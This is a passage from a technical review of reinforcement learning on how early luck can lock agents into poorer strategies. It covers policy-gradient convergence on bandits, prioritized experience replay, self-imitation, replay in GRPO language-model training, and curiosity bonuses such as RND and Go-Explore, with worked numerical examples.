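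These guarantees also assume that the agent knows its true expected reward. When payouts are noisy, the proof also uses a learning rate that depends on the arms' true average rewards. A real agent has to estimate the baseline, and early luck can distort that estimate. If the estimate starts at 0 and all rewards are positive, updates are committal whichever arm the agent samples, until the estimate rises enough. GRPO's group average avoids this particular delay because it is computed from the current policy's answers.

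### Certain to succeed eventually

The ordinary softmax policy gradient can avoid permanent lock-in without a baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in a bandit whose arms all have different average rewards, this method converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. An earlier guarantee, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), required a very small rate.

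The proof first shows that the agent can't sample a single arm forever, because its steps get smaller and the other arms' combined probability therefore shrinks no faster than about 1/t. So it must sample at least two arms infinitely often. The worst of these gives less reward than the policy's average, so its preference keeps falling. The best arm can't stop being sampled in the meantime, because its probability would have to become vanishingly small compared with the declining arm's. Repeating the argument eliminates the worse arms one by one.

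The paper's experiment shows that this may mean little in practice. It used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran ten seeds for a million steps at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best policy at the end or had spent most of its steps stuck, as were three in ten at 1,000. The successful runs at these two higher rates came much closer to the best policy than the runs at lower rates, so faster learning again came with a greater risk of a long delay. For this bandit, the 2024 guarantee would have required a rate below about 0.00007.

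The theorem guarantees that the agent will find the better arm with probability 1, but the delay can be very long. In the earlier two-armed bandit with a baseline of −1, suppose the agent uses the ordinary gradient instead, which lowers θ by αp after a pull of the worse arm. If α is 100, the starting odds are even, and the first pull is the worse arm, θ falls by 50 and the probability of the better arm drops to about 2 × 10⁻²². At a million pulls per second, the agent would then need more than 160 million years on average to try the better arm, even if that probability fell no further.

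### How small does the learning rate have to be?

Regret, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm, includes what is lost while waiting for the agent to favor that arm. For two arms, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for the learning rate, proportional to the gap between the arms' average rewards. Below this threshold, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls, so each tenfold increase in pulls adds about the same loss. Above it, regret can grow much faster on some bandits.

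With more arms, the learning rate may have to be far smaller. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, constructed a bandit with one best arm, a second-best arm with a slightly lower reward, and several very bad arms. At first the bad arms lower the policy's average reward, so both good arms have a large advantage over it. An arm's preference rises on average in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. Suppose the best arm has a probability of 4% and chance has raised the second-best arm to 6%. If both have an advantage of about 0.9, their preferences rise on average by 0.036 and 0.054 times the learning rate, so the second-best arm's lead widens.

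By the time the policy has almost stopped choosing the bad arms, it gives nearly all the probability to one of the two good arms. Lattimore says the process "picks a winner" at random unless the learning rate is roughly the square of the gap or smaller. That limit is about 0.01 for a gap of 0.1 and a few millionths for a gap of 0.002.

Positive surprise helps create the problem here. Both good arms really do give much more reward than the agent expects, and the one it happens to sample more often is reinforced more. A value baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so it wouldn't remove this tendency for a lead to grow. The loss per pull is only the small gap between the two arms, so this lock-in is mild, but the loss adds up if the agent pulls the worse one for the rest of a long run.

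Lattimore analysed a continuous-time approximation, in which updates are continuous and the randomness comes from the rewards. Simulations with ordinary step-by-step updates behaved similarly, except when there were only three arms, which suggests that the effect requires more bad arms.

In a follow-up, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved a low-regret guarantee for step-by-step updates. The learning rate must be no larger than

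Δmin² / (120 × Δmax × log(nk))

where Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm and a worse one, n is the number of pulls and k is the number of arms. With ten arms, gaps from 0.1 to 1 and a million pulls, the limit is about 0.000005.

That condition is sufficient, but larger rates may also work well on many bandits. At a rate small enough to satisfy it, the proof's bound on regret is too loose to be useful within a million pulls. Even without its constant factor, the bound is about 60 million, whereas an agent that pulled the worst arm every time would lose only one million.

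The results of *Small steps no more* and Lattimore are compatible. *Small steps no more* proves convergence for a fixed bandit as the number of pulls grows without limit. Lattimore instead fixes the number of pulls, then constructs a bandit, with more arms for longer runs, on which the agent may still be losing at the end. The chance of that stays above some fixed level however long the run is. The agent would recover given enough further pulls, but training runs have a fixed budget, so Lattimore's kind of result is usually more relevant to them.

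### Longer tasks and shared parameters

A bandit is a reinforcement learning task with only one state. A method that can fail on bandits can fail on the larger class of tasks, but success on bandits doesn't guarantee success on longer tasks. The convergence theorem in *Small steps no more*, the regret results of Baudry and colleagues and of Lattimore, and the theorems of Chung and colleagues cover only bandits. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends its guarantee to tasks with a finite number of states, if the agent can start in any of them, knows the true value of its actions and has a separate preference for every action in every state.

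To test longer tasks, Chung and colleagues had an agent move through four rooms on a 10 × 10 grid. Two rooms next to the starting room held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held one worth 1. They used the natural gradient and again shifted the minimum-variance baseline up and down by equal amounts, with 50 runs per setting. Policies with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to earn less. With the baseline shifted down by 1, the agents ended up unable to reach any goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to better returns, though the agents didn't fully converge on the best route.

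The pattern was much weaker with the ordinary gradient. The same shifts made little difference, and when the researchers scaled them to the size of the agent's advantages, the higher baseline preserved more entropy but reduced the returns. The researchers say they don't fully understand why. So keeping a policy undecided for longer doesn't guarantee that it will end up better.

Most practical agents also share parameters between actions, which can trap them even without any randomness. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions worth 12, 8 and 4. Each action's preference is a weighted sum of two fixed features, and the agent learns only the two weights. The features are (8, 0) for the best action, (2, 5) for the second and (2, 1) for the worst.

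Suppose the agent starts with nearly all its probability on the worst action and almost none on the best. The easiest improvement is to switch to the second action, mainly by raising the second weight. This doesn't help the best action, because its second feature is 0. The second action's lead over the best one grows, and from some starting points the agent never reaches the best action, even with exact gradients and no sampling noise. Different seeds could therefore lead to different outcomes because they give the agent different starting points, without any lucky or unlucky experience.

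Lin and colleagues also prove that if the features meet certain conditions, the agent reaches the best action at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards. One condition is that some weighting of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. This condition isn't sufficient by itself, because the example above meets it and the agent still fails. These theorems assume fixed features, whereas a neural network's features change as it learns.

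## Does replaying the most surprising experiences give early flukes too much weight?

The policy-gradient methods described so far learn from each action once, whereas an agent with prioritized replay can reuse a lucky result many times.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, developed the standard version. Each stored experience is a single step: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its priority p is the absolute value of its TD error, |δ|, plus a tiny constant that keeps it above zero. The agent draws experience i with probability

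P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

The exponent α sets how strongly priority affects which experiences are replayed. At α = 0, every experience is equally likely to be drawn, which is uniform replay. At α = 1, an experience with twice the priority is drawn twice as often.

Drawing some experiences more often changes the average update. To compensate, the agent multiplies each update by an importance weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

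where N is the number of experiences in the buffer. At β = 1, an experience that the agent draws ten times as often as under uniform replay counts a tenth as much each time. At β = 0 there is no correction. After the update, the agent stores the new |δ| as the experience's priority. New experiences start with the highest priority in the buffer, so a recent result is likely to be replayed soon whether or not it was lucky.

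Prioritized replay ranks experiences by the size of the error, regardless of its sign, so it replays a surprising loss as often as an equally surprising win. If a lucky start makes an agent overvalue an option and the agent then loses, prioritized replay also speeds up the correction.

Replaying a rare success can also be useful. Schaul and colleagues built a task in which the agent must choose correctly between two actions at each of up to 16 steps, and one mistake ends the attempt. At the longest setting, random play succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. They filled the buffer with every possible attempt, including exactly one success, and prioritized replay learned the correct values with far fewer updates than uniform replay. That success was rare, but repeating its actions would always produce it again. Adding prioritized replay to a standard agent raised its score on 41 of 49 Atari games.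 The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play.

### Surprise that never fades

When rewards are fixed, replaying an experience makes it less surprising. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten replays shrink an error of 1 to about 0.11, and the experience's priority falls with it. But if a slot machine pays half the time, the error never fades, even once the agent's estimate is correct. Those pulls therefore keep their priority however often the agent replays them.

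Suppose 1% of the transitions in a buffer have random rewards and |δ| = 1, while the rest have |δ| = 0.01. Under uniform replay, the transitions with random rewards make up 1% of the draws. They make up about 14% at α = 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose, and about 50% at α = 1.

"Prioritized Experience Replay" also tested a version that sets each experience's priority to 1 divided by its rank when the buffer is sorted by |δ|. The size of an extreme error then no longer matters beyond its effect on rank, but experiences with random outcomes still take the top ranks. In a buffer of a million experiences, at the recommended α of 0.7, the top 1% gets about 24% of the draws.

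Full importance weighting (β = 1) brings the random 1% back to 1% of the total weight, although it still makes up 14% of the agent's draws. Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 and raise it to 1 by the end of training, because they expect a small bias to matter little while the policy is still changing. At β = 0.4, the random 1% has about 5% of the total weight. The correction is weakest early in training, when a fluke has the most time to affect what the agent tries.

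### How replay can overvalue a gamble

Extra weight on random results does more than waste updates if the surprises are lopsided. Suppose an option pays 1 on 10% of tries and 0 otherwise, and the buffer holds wins and losses in exactly those proportions. If the agent's estimate is V, a win has an error of 1 − V and a loss has an error of −V. At a low V, wins are much more surprising, so the agent replays each of them more often. The estimate stops rising when the two sides balance:

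0.1 × (1 − V)^c = 0.9 × V^c, where c = 1 + α(1 − β)

| Replay setting | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|
| Uniform, or any α with β = 1 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 0.17 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 0.20 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.25 |

In the last three rows, the agent would prefer this gamble to an option that always pays 0.15. Taking the gamble more often won't fix the estimate, because the data are already right and the distortion comes from how the agent replays them. Uncorrected prioritized replay can therefore weaken the usual protection against overestimates. It can also cause underestimates. At α = 1 and β = 0, the estimate for an option that pays on 90% of tries settles at 0.75. These errors would occur with every seed, so they are a systematic bias and not lock-in as defined here.

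Full weighting removes this bias but can't correct an unrepresentative buffer. If an agent has tried an option once and won, its stored results for that option average 1, and any kind of replay will move the estimate towards 1. The agent can find out that the win was lucky only by trying the option again.

### Noise, neural networks and prioritized replay

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, tested how noise affects prioritized replay. Their main task was a row of 50 states with a reward of 1 at the far end. In one experiment, the agent estimated the value of each state under random movement, and the researchers added lopsided noise with an average of zero to the final reward. A simplified prioritized replay with α = 1 and no importance weights did badly, as the calculation above would suggest. The standard version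 did well. The researchers credit its importance weights and its use of some uniform draws, but only 0.1% of its draws were uniform, so the weights and the lower α probably explain most of the improvement.

They also proposed a variant that sets priority by expected error. A second estimator learns the average TD error for each state, so errors of +0.5 and −0.5 from a fair coin toss cancel out, while a consistent error of +0.2 remains. With noisy rewards, this variant did better than the stripped-down version but not as well as the standard one.

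Even without noise, prioritized replay can overvalue an early success for a while, though nothing about it was lucky. When a neural network estimated the values, the stripped-down version's error rose early in training before falling again. This was probably because the agent kept replaying the rewarded final step and the network generalized its high value to nearby states. Those inflated values then became the targets for other states, so the overestimate spread. The spike shrank when the researchers computed targets from an older copy of the network and refreshed the copy less often.

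Prioritized replay estimated values faster than uniform replay when the agent stored a separate value for each state. But when the agent had to choose actions on the same row of states, uniform replay did at least as well as the three main prioritized versions, and with neural networks the differences were inconclusive. Prioritized replay also had no clear benefit on four other control tasks with 100 seeds each. The expected-error variant didn't generally beat uniform replay either, so Panahi and colleagues concluded that noise isn't the main reason prioritized replay falls short.

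In robot-control tasks, prioritized replay may do harm because it trains two different networks on the same surprising experiences. Actor-critic methods have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value to guide the actor's training. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* that a large TD error often means the critic is wrong about the current or next state, so the experience is useful for correcting the critic but not for training the actor. Their method trains the critic on large errors and the actor on small ones, with some uniformly drawn experiences for both, and it outperformed standard prioritized replay. Their proof assumes that a perfect critic has zero error on every step, but when rewards are random, its errors are zero only on average. The proof therefore explains the harm from a mistaken critic better than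 the harm from chance.

### Prioritizing what the agent can still learn

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses noise by splitting the expected squared error into epistemic uncertainty, which learning can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. For example, if a fair coin toss is scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, an estimate of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.29. Moving the estimate to 0.5 would remove 0.04 of this, and the other 0.25 is due to chance.

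A real agent doesn't know the true average, so it can't calculate this split directly. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues trained an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict a range of possible returns, and used the networks' disagreement and their distance from the training target to estimate the removable part. Disagreement alone would miss cases where all the networks make the same mistake. The priority depends on the ratio of removable to irreducible uncertainty, because a sample from a noisy source gives less information about the average. On 57 Atari games, the method beat baselines including prioritized replay. In further tests, they kept the ensemble and changed only the priority, which makes it more likely that the priority itself caused the improvement.

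*Query The Agent* (2022) had already used epistemic uncertainty as a replay priority, but most alternatives still rely on TD error, according to *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026). One exception uses the gap between the expected and actual immediate reward. That gap excludes errors in the estimated value of the next state but still includes randomness in the reward.

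Better replay priorities still can't replace exploration. An agent that has pulled a slot machine only twice and won both times should be very uncertain about the machine's payout rate, and replaying those two pulls can't reduce that uncertainty.

### Learning only from good surprises

Some methods ignore bad surprises, which makes luck harder to correct. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trains agents to repeat past actions that turned out better than expected. The agent compares R, the total discounted reward that followed an action, with V, its current estimate of the return from the state where it acted. If R is higher, the agent makes the action more likely and raises the estimate, both in proportion to R − V; otherwise it ignores the experience. It also uses R − V, or zero if that is negative, as the replay priority.

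Self-imitation works well when success is rare but repeatable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door. An ordinary actor-critic agent often picked up the key by chance but didn't learn to do it consistently. With self-imitation, the agent quickly learned to get the key, and this early commitment to a lucky find led it to explore further and learn to open the door.

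The method's theoretical justification requires a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same result. There, a return of 1 proves that the action can be worth at least 1. If a gamble returns 1 on 10% of tries, a win shows only that 1 is possible, but self-imitation updates would keep raising the estimate towards 1 because they leave out the losses. The full algorithm also makes ordinary updates from new experience, which pull the estimate back down, but in the Atari experiments it made four self-imitation updates for each ordinary one.

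Self-imitation can also lock an agent into an early strategy when rewards aren't random. Oh and colleagues warn that it can hurt if small rewards are close by and collecting them doesn't help the agent find larger ones. They designed a test with two apples worth 1 each and a treasure that the agent needs a key to reach. An agent that happens to find the apples first has a real success to imitate, but repeating it doesn't help the agent reach the treasure.

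Return-conditioned policies have a similar problem for a different reason. A method such as Decision Transformer trains a network to predict which action a past agent took, given the situation and the return that followed. When given a high target return, the network outputs the kind of action that preceded high returns in the data. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 3 on 10% of tries and nothing otherwise. Every return of 3 in the data came from the gamble, so a network given a target of 3 will always gamble and earn 0.3 on average. If the target is 1, it will choose the safe action.

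*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling example to show that these methods can fail even with unlimited data. It proves that they can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance in the environment. The greedy slot-machine agent had too few results from the better option, but these methods can have data that describe every option perfectly and still treat whatever happened after an action as caused by it.

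### Old answers in language-model training

Standard GRPO uses each answer for one update and then discards it. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, instead keep answers for up to ten training steps and replay those with large advantages, positive or negative, more often. If one answer out of eight is correct, its rescaled advantage is about 2.65, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. When α, the exponent applied to the size of the advantage, is 0.5, the correct answer is 2.65 times as likely to be replayed as any particular wrong one. At α = 1, it is seven times as likely, so it is replayed as often as all seven wrong answers combined.

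Such an answer may show a good method that the model rarely uses, or it may be a fluke. The training program checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number gets full reward. The stored advantage also never changes, so if the model later solves the same problem seven times out of eight, the old answer keeps its advantage of 2.65, while a new correct answer would get only 0.38. The ten-step limit keeps this mismatch from growing for long by removing old answers, and every update also includes all the latest useful answers.

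The researchers left out importance weights because full weighting would give the same average update as uniform replay, removing the extra emphasis they wanted. Their method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over ordinary GRPO by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter results varied considerably across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.25 points for the new method. Replay also meant training on more text, and with equal training computation, the 4-billion-parameter model's lead was 0.75 points on the four hardest benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model, trained once with smaller batches, gained only 0.13 points.

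Strengthening prioritization by raising α from 0.5 to 1 had mixed results in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy fell from 16.58% to 15.96% with one replayed answer for every two new ones, but rose from 15.99% to 16.53% with equal numbers of each. Each setting had only one seed, so these results don't establish that stronger prioritization is harmful. Keeping answers for 60 steps lowered accuracy to 15.28%, below the 15.75% of ordinary GRPO.

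In the main experiments, pass@k rose at all three model sizes, by nearly seven points for the largest. This counts against the idea that replay narrowed the models to a few answers, although it doesn't show whether the correct answers used different methods.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* gradually reduces priorities as experiences age instead of setting an age limit. It multiplies each priority by e^(−age/τ), so with its default τ of 500 a priority halves about every 350 updates. On a simple version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the best score was 0.49 without replay, −0.91 with prioritized replay and 2.30 with fading priorities. Prioritized replay without fading did worse than no replay on all seven main tasks, though one of the differences was tiny. But these experiments based priority on the size of the reward, not the prediction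 error, so a fully expected success could keep a high priority. The failures are therefore stronger evidence about the effects of outdated experience than about the effects of surprise.

Choosing which problems to practise can create a similar trap. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) generates new answers each time but favours problems the model solves about half the time. A problem's priority is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so a problem solved four times out of eight scores 0.25 and one solved once out of eight scores 0.11. Yoo and colleagues' method would give that single correct answer a high priority, whereas Fatemi's rule gives the whole problem a low one.

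The first few answers can strongly affect how much practice a problem gets. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, which can make the problem look unsolvable. To guard against this, Fatemi kept solved and apparently unsolvable problems in separate pools and retested a few at intervals. Fatemi also chose 12.5% of training batches at random. Even so, more than 600 of the 1,000 problems remained unseen after 250 steps, whereas uniform sampling would have covered them all. Unseen problems started with a priority of 0.2, so any problem with three to five correct answers out of eight was chosen ahead of them. Accuracy was usually higher than with uniform sampling during those 250 steps, but it fluctuated and seemed to level off in longer runs. Fatemi suggests limited exposure to unseen problems as one possible reason.

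### Has anyone counted the stuck runs?

None of these studies reports how many training runs ended with a worse strategy because of early luck. Most compare average scores, and a low average could come from lock-in, slow learning or a damaged network.

Schaul and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared learning curves on a few Atari games. Full importance weighting slowed early learning but sometimes gave better final results, and they judged that it lowered the risk of "premature convergence". The unweighted version also used a step size a quarter as large, so the differences may not be due to the weighting alone. The researchers didn't check whether early outcomes predicted which runs stopped improving.

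Panahi and colleagues plotted 100 individual runs on a task where falling off a cliff carries a large penalty. With uniform replay, performance occasionally collapsed, even late in training. Collapses were less common with standard prioritized replay and least common with versions based on the expected error. These runs had learned a good policy and temporarily lost it, which is a different problem from never giving up a poor one.

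## Do curiosity bonuses free an agent from an early strategy or tie it to another?

A curiosity bonus is an extra reward for going somewhere new or unpredictable, and the agent trains on the sum of this bonus and the task reward. The bonus can draw the agent away from a strategy that looked good because of early luck and lead it to try something new, whereas replay can only reuse what it has already tried. But the agent also learns to collect bonuses, and it can settle on a good source of those instead.

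### Three ways to calculate a bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. It is 1/n or 1/√n on the nth visit, so it falls to 0.01 or 0.1 by the hundredth. Exact visit counts are little use when the agent sees camera images or game screens, because it hardly ever sees the same picture twice.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, based the bonus on the error of a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action:

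bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers, called features, that a network computes from the next image, and φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of that list. The bars and the square mean the sum of squared differences, and η sets the size of the bonus. The network learns its features by guessing, from two successive images, which action the agent took. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with that guess, so the features should omit them.

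Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, doesn't predict the future at all. One network, f, has random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the states the agent visits:

bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network and uses the copying error as the agent's bonus. The error is high on unfamiliar states and falls as the agent sees more states like them, so it works as a rough visit count. RND therefore rewards novelty more than surprise.

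### From a coin to a treasure

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a coin worth 1. The right door leads through two empty rooms to a treasure worth 5. Taking either prize ends the attempt. A greedy agent that finds the coin first will take it on every later attempt.

With a bonus of 2/√n for entering a room for the nth time, an agent that looks one room ahead values the coin room at 1 + 2 = 3 on the first visit, 2 on the fourth and 1.89 on the fifth. The first empty room is still worth 2, so the agent goes right by the fifth attempt. Each new room then gives a bonus of 2, more than the agent would get by going back, so it continues until it reaches the treasure. Once its value estimates include the treasure, it keeps going right even after the bonuses have faded.

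Whether the agent leaves the coin depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5/√n, the first empty room would be worth only 0.5, and the same agent would never leave.

Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity bonus in a nine-room 3D maze with a single reward at the goal. When the shortest route to the goal took 270 steps, the agent with the bonus learned to reach it every time. When the route took 350 steps, they report that this agent succeeded in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three. An agent without a bonus failed in every run at both distances.

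The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge contains a harder version of the coin problem. Its first level has six doors and four single-use keys, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate reward for opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus for saving keys was too small to offset that lost reward, so their agent only rarely discovered the right strategy. They concluded that the bonus is enough for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions but not for exploring plans that coordinate choices over a long time.

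### The noisy TV

A forward model can't predict the next image on a television showing static, however long it trains, so an agent with a bonus for prediction error may keep watching. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Even a small bonus can outweigh a distant goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal worth 1 that is 350 steps away is worth about 0.03 now, while a bonus of 0.01 on every step, forever, is worth 1.

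Burda and colleagues found the same problem in games without a TV. They compared RND with a forward-model bonus and with PPO, the training method underneath both, without any bonus:

| Game | PPO alone | Forward-model bonus | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary the model couldn't predict which room would come next. That kept the bonus high, and the agent scored much lower than it would have without it. RND avoids this problem because both rooms are familiar and it doesn't have to predict which one the agent will see. In Venture, though, the forward-model bonus helped a lot.

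*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a TV in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, but after enough training some agents still learned to collect the reward consistently.

Features that leave out what the agent can't control solve part of the problem. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with static, their agent got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did badly. But if the agent holds a remote control, its actions affect the screen, so the features have to include the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the method failed in this case, whereas agents using visit counts reliably avoided noisy TVs in small grid worlds. Counts work there because the TV has few channels, and each one soon becomes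 familiar.

RND has the same weakness when the TV has unlimited channels, because every picture is new. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents in a 3D maze could switch on a source of random images at any time, and RND gave its highest bonuses for watching them. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one that trained to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the TV, yet adding the TV lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

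In *Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected*, Modirshanechi (2024) found that people also stayed attracted to a random part of an environment, and that novelty-seeking explained their exploration best even where it was a poor strategy.

Noise of this kind would attract an agent whatever its random seed. This attraction is a systematic bias, like the overvalued gamble in prioritized replay, and not lock-in as defined here, although chance can affect how soon an agent finds the TV.

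### Paying only for what the agent can learn

As with replay priorities, most remedies try to separate errors that learning can remove from those due to chance. One rewards learning progress, meaning improvement in the predictions. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes two recent versions. Active World Model Learning compares the current model's error with that of a slowly updated copy, so the bonus disappears when the model stops improving. Curiosity-Critic learns to estimate the expected error and subtracts it from the actual error, much as a value baseline is subtracted from reward. If a fair coin always produces a squared error of 0.25 and the expected error is also 0.25, the bonus is zero.

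Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. After one head and one tail, another head moves its estimate of the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.6. After 49 of each, another head moves it only to about 0.505. The prediction error is 0.5 in both cases, but the later head teaches the agent almost nothing. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) tested a related bonus, based on changes in the agent's estimate of its situation, in mazes where some blocks changed colour at random. This bonus withstood the noise better than a prediction-error bonus.

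A third method trains several models on the agent's experience and gives the agent a bonus when their predictions differ. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) gives this bonus as the variance of the predictions. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.06. After enough tosses of a fair coin, the models all predict about 0.5, so the bonus fades even though the tosses remain unpredictable.

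These methods take more computation to run. Burda and colleagues chose RND partly because measures of learning progress were hard to use at scale. The methods also don't always explore better when there is no noise. In the 270-step maze, an information-gain method reached the goal 46% of the time on average, compared with 100% for Pathak and colleagues' bonus, though the two used different training algorithms.

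Hugessen and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to choose, before each episode, whether the agent should seek or avoid surprise. The bandit scores each option by how much it changes the variety of states the agent sees, measured as entropy, compared with acting randomly. If entropy is 2 under random behaviour, 3 when seeking surprise and 1.8 when avoiding it, the scores are 50% and 10%, so the bandit is more likely to choose seeking. The resulting agent consistently found the goal in their static maze.

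### A reward that moves

Task rewards usually stay the same during training, but a curiosity bonus shrinks as the agent collects it, and the agent's value estimates fall more slowly than the bonus does. With a learning rate of 0.2, an agent that valued a state at 1 because of its bonus still values it at 0.33 five visits after the bonus is gone. This overestimate, like others, shrinks as the agent keeps returning to the state.

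Curiosity bonuses may have a more serious effect on the policy. They are never negative, so if the baseline starts at zero, updates are committal until it catches up. An agent that turns left at random may become more likely to turn left again only because everything there was new. Burda and colleagues used separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, partly because only the bonus changes during training, but they found no benefit from separating them when neither estimate counted rewards past the end of a game.

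The first turn seems to matter in practice. When Burda and colleagues reran their best setting on Montezuma's Revenge with ten new seeds, the scores differed greatly from those of the original five. They thought this was probably because a few discrete choices, such as going left or right from the first room, dominate the results, but they had also changed their code between the two experiments.

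Agents can also settle into odd habits once they have collected every task reward they know how to get. The RND agent kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

An agent may lose skills it already had when the bonus runs out. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It covered an average distance of 319 on level 3 without further training, but 97 after more curiosity-only training there. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point, and everything before that point had become familiar. It was therefore updating its policy with almost no reward, and its behaviour slowly degenerated.

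### Why the order of early visits matters

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent can lose a promising route by using up the novelty along it, a problem called detachment. In the paper's example, an agent starts between two mazes. Suppose the west maze has twenty rooms in a row with a treasure in the last, the east maze is a dead end, and the bonus is 1/√n.

If an agent happens to explore the east maze first, it uses up the bonuses there and then turns west. Each new room gives a bonus of 1, and these bonuses lead the agent to the treasure.

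Now suppose the agent starts in the west, visits the first ten rooms a hundred times each, and then wanders into the east maze by chance. Everything there is new, so it stays until those bonuses are gone too. The eleventh room in the west would still give a bonus of 1, but the ten rooms before it now give about 0.1 each, no more than anywhere else near the start. The agent may also have forgotten the way, because its network has been training on the east maze. The two agents differ only in the order of their early visits.

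This is much closer to lock-in than the noisy TV is. Restoring the bonuses over time wouldn't reliably help, because the agent could repeat the same sequence.

Ecoffet and colleagues also describe derailment, in which an agent remembers a promising place but can't get back to it. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do. If the route back takes 100 exact actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it only about 0.6% of the time.

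Their remedy, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached. It picks one, returns there without random actions, and then explores. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each game screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale image and treats screens that look the same at that size as one entry. Every entry keeps some chance of being picked, so the agent never gives up a route for good.

The method in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous record was 11,618. It scored 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing. The versions that achieved these scores returned to earlier states by reloading the simulator, which a physical robot can't do. A final training stage turned the routes they found into a policy that could handle randomness.

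Remembering and returning help a great deal, but we can't tell from these gains how much of the problem was detachment, because Go-Explore also addresses derailment. A closer comparison used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. An agent with a count-based bonus over the same categories as Go-Explore's archive never found a reward in a billion frames, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore used. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute that failure to derailment, since the agent received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

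### Curiosity in language models

A language model solving a mathematics problem can't get stuck watching unpredictable noise, as a curious agent can in front of a television, because each next state depends only on the token the model chose. A curiosity bonus therefore has to reward unusual answers rather than surprising next states, and most unusual answers are wrong.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measure how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it. The measure B is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. The training reward is then

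r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight that falls during training. With the values they used, κ = 3 and α = 1, the bonus can never exceed a third of the original reward.
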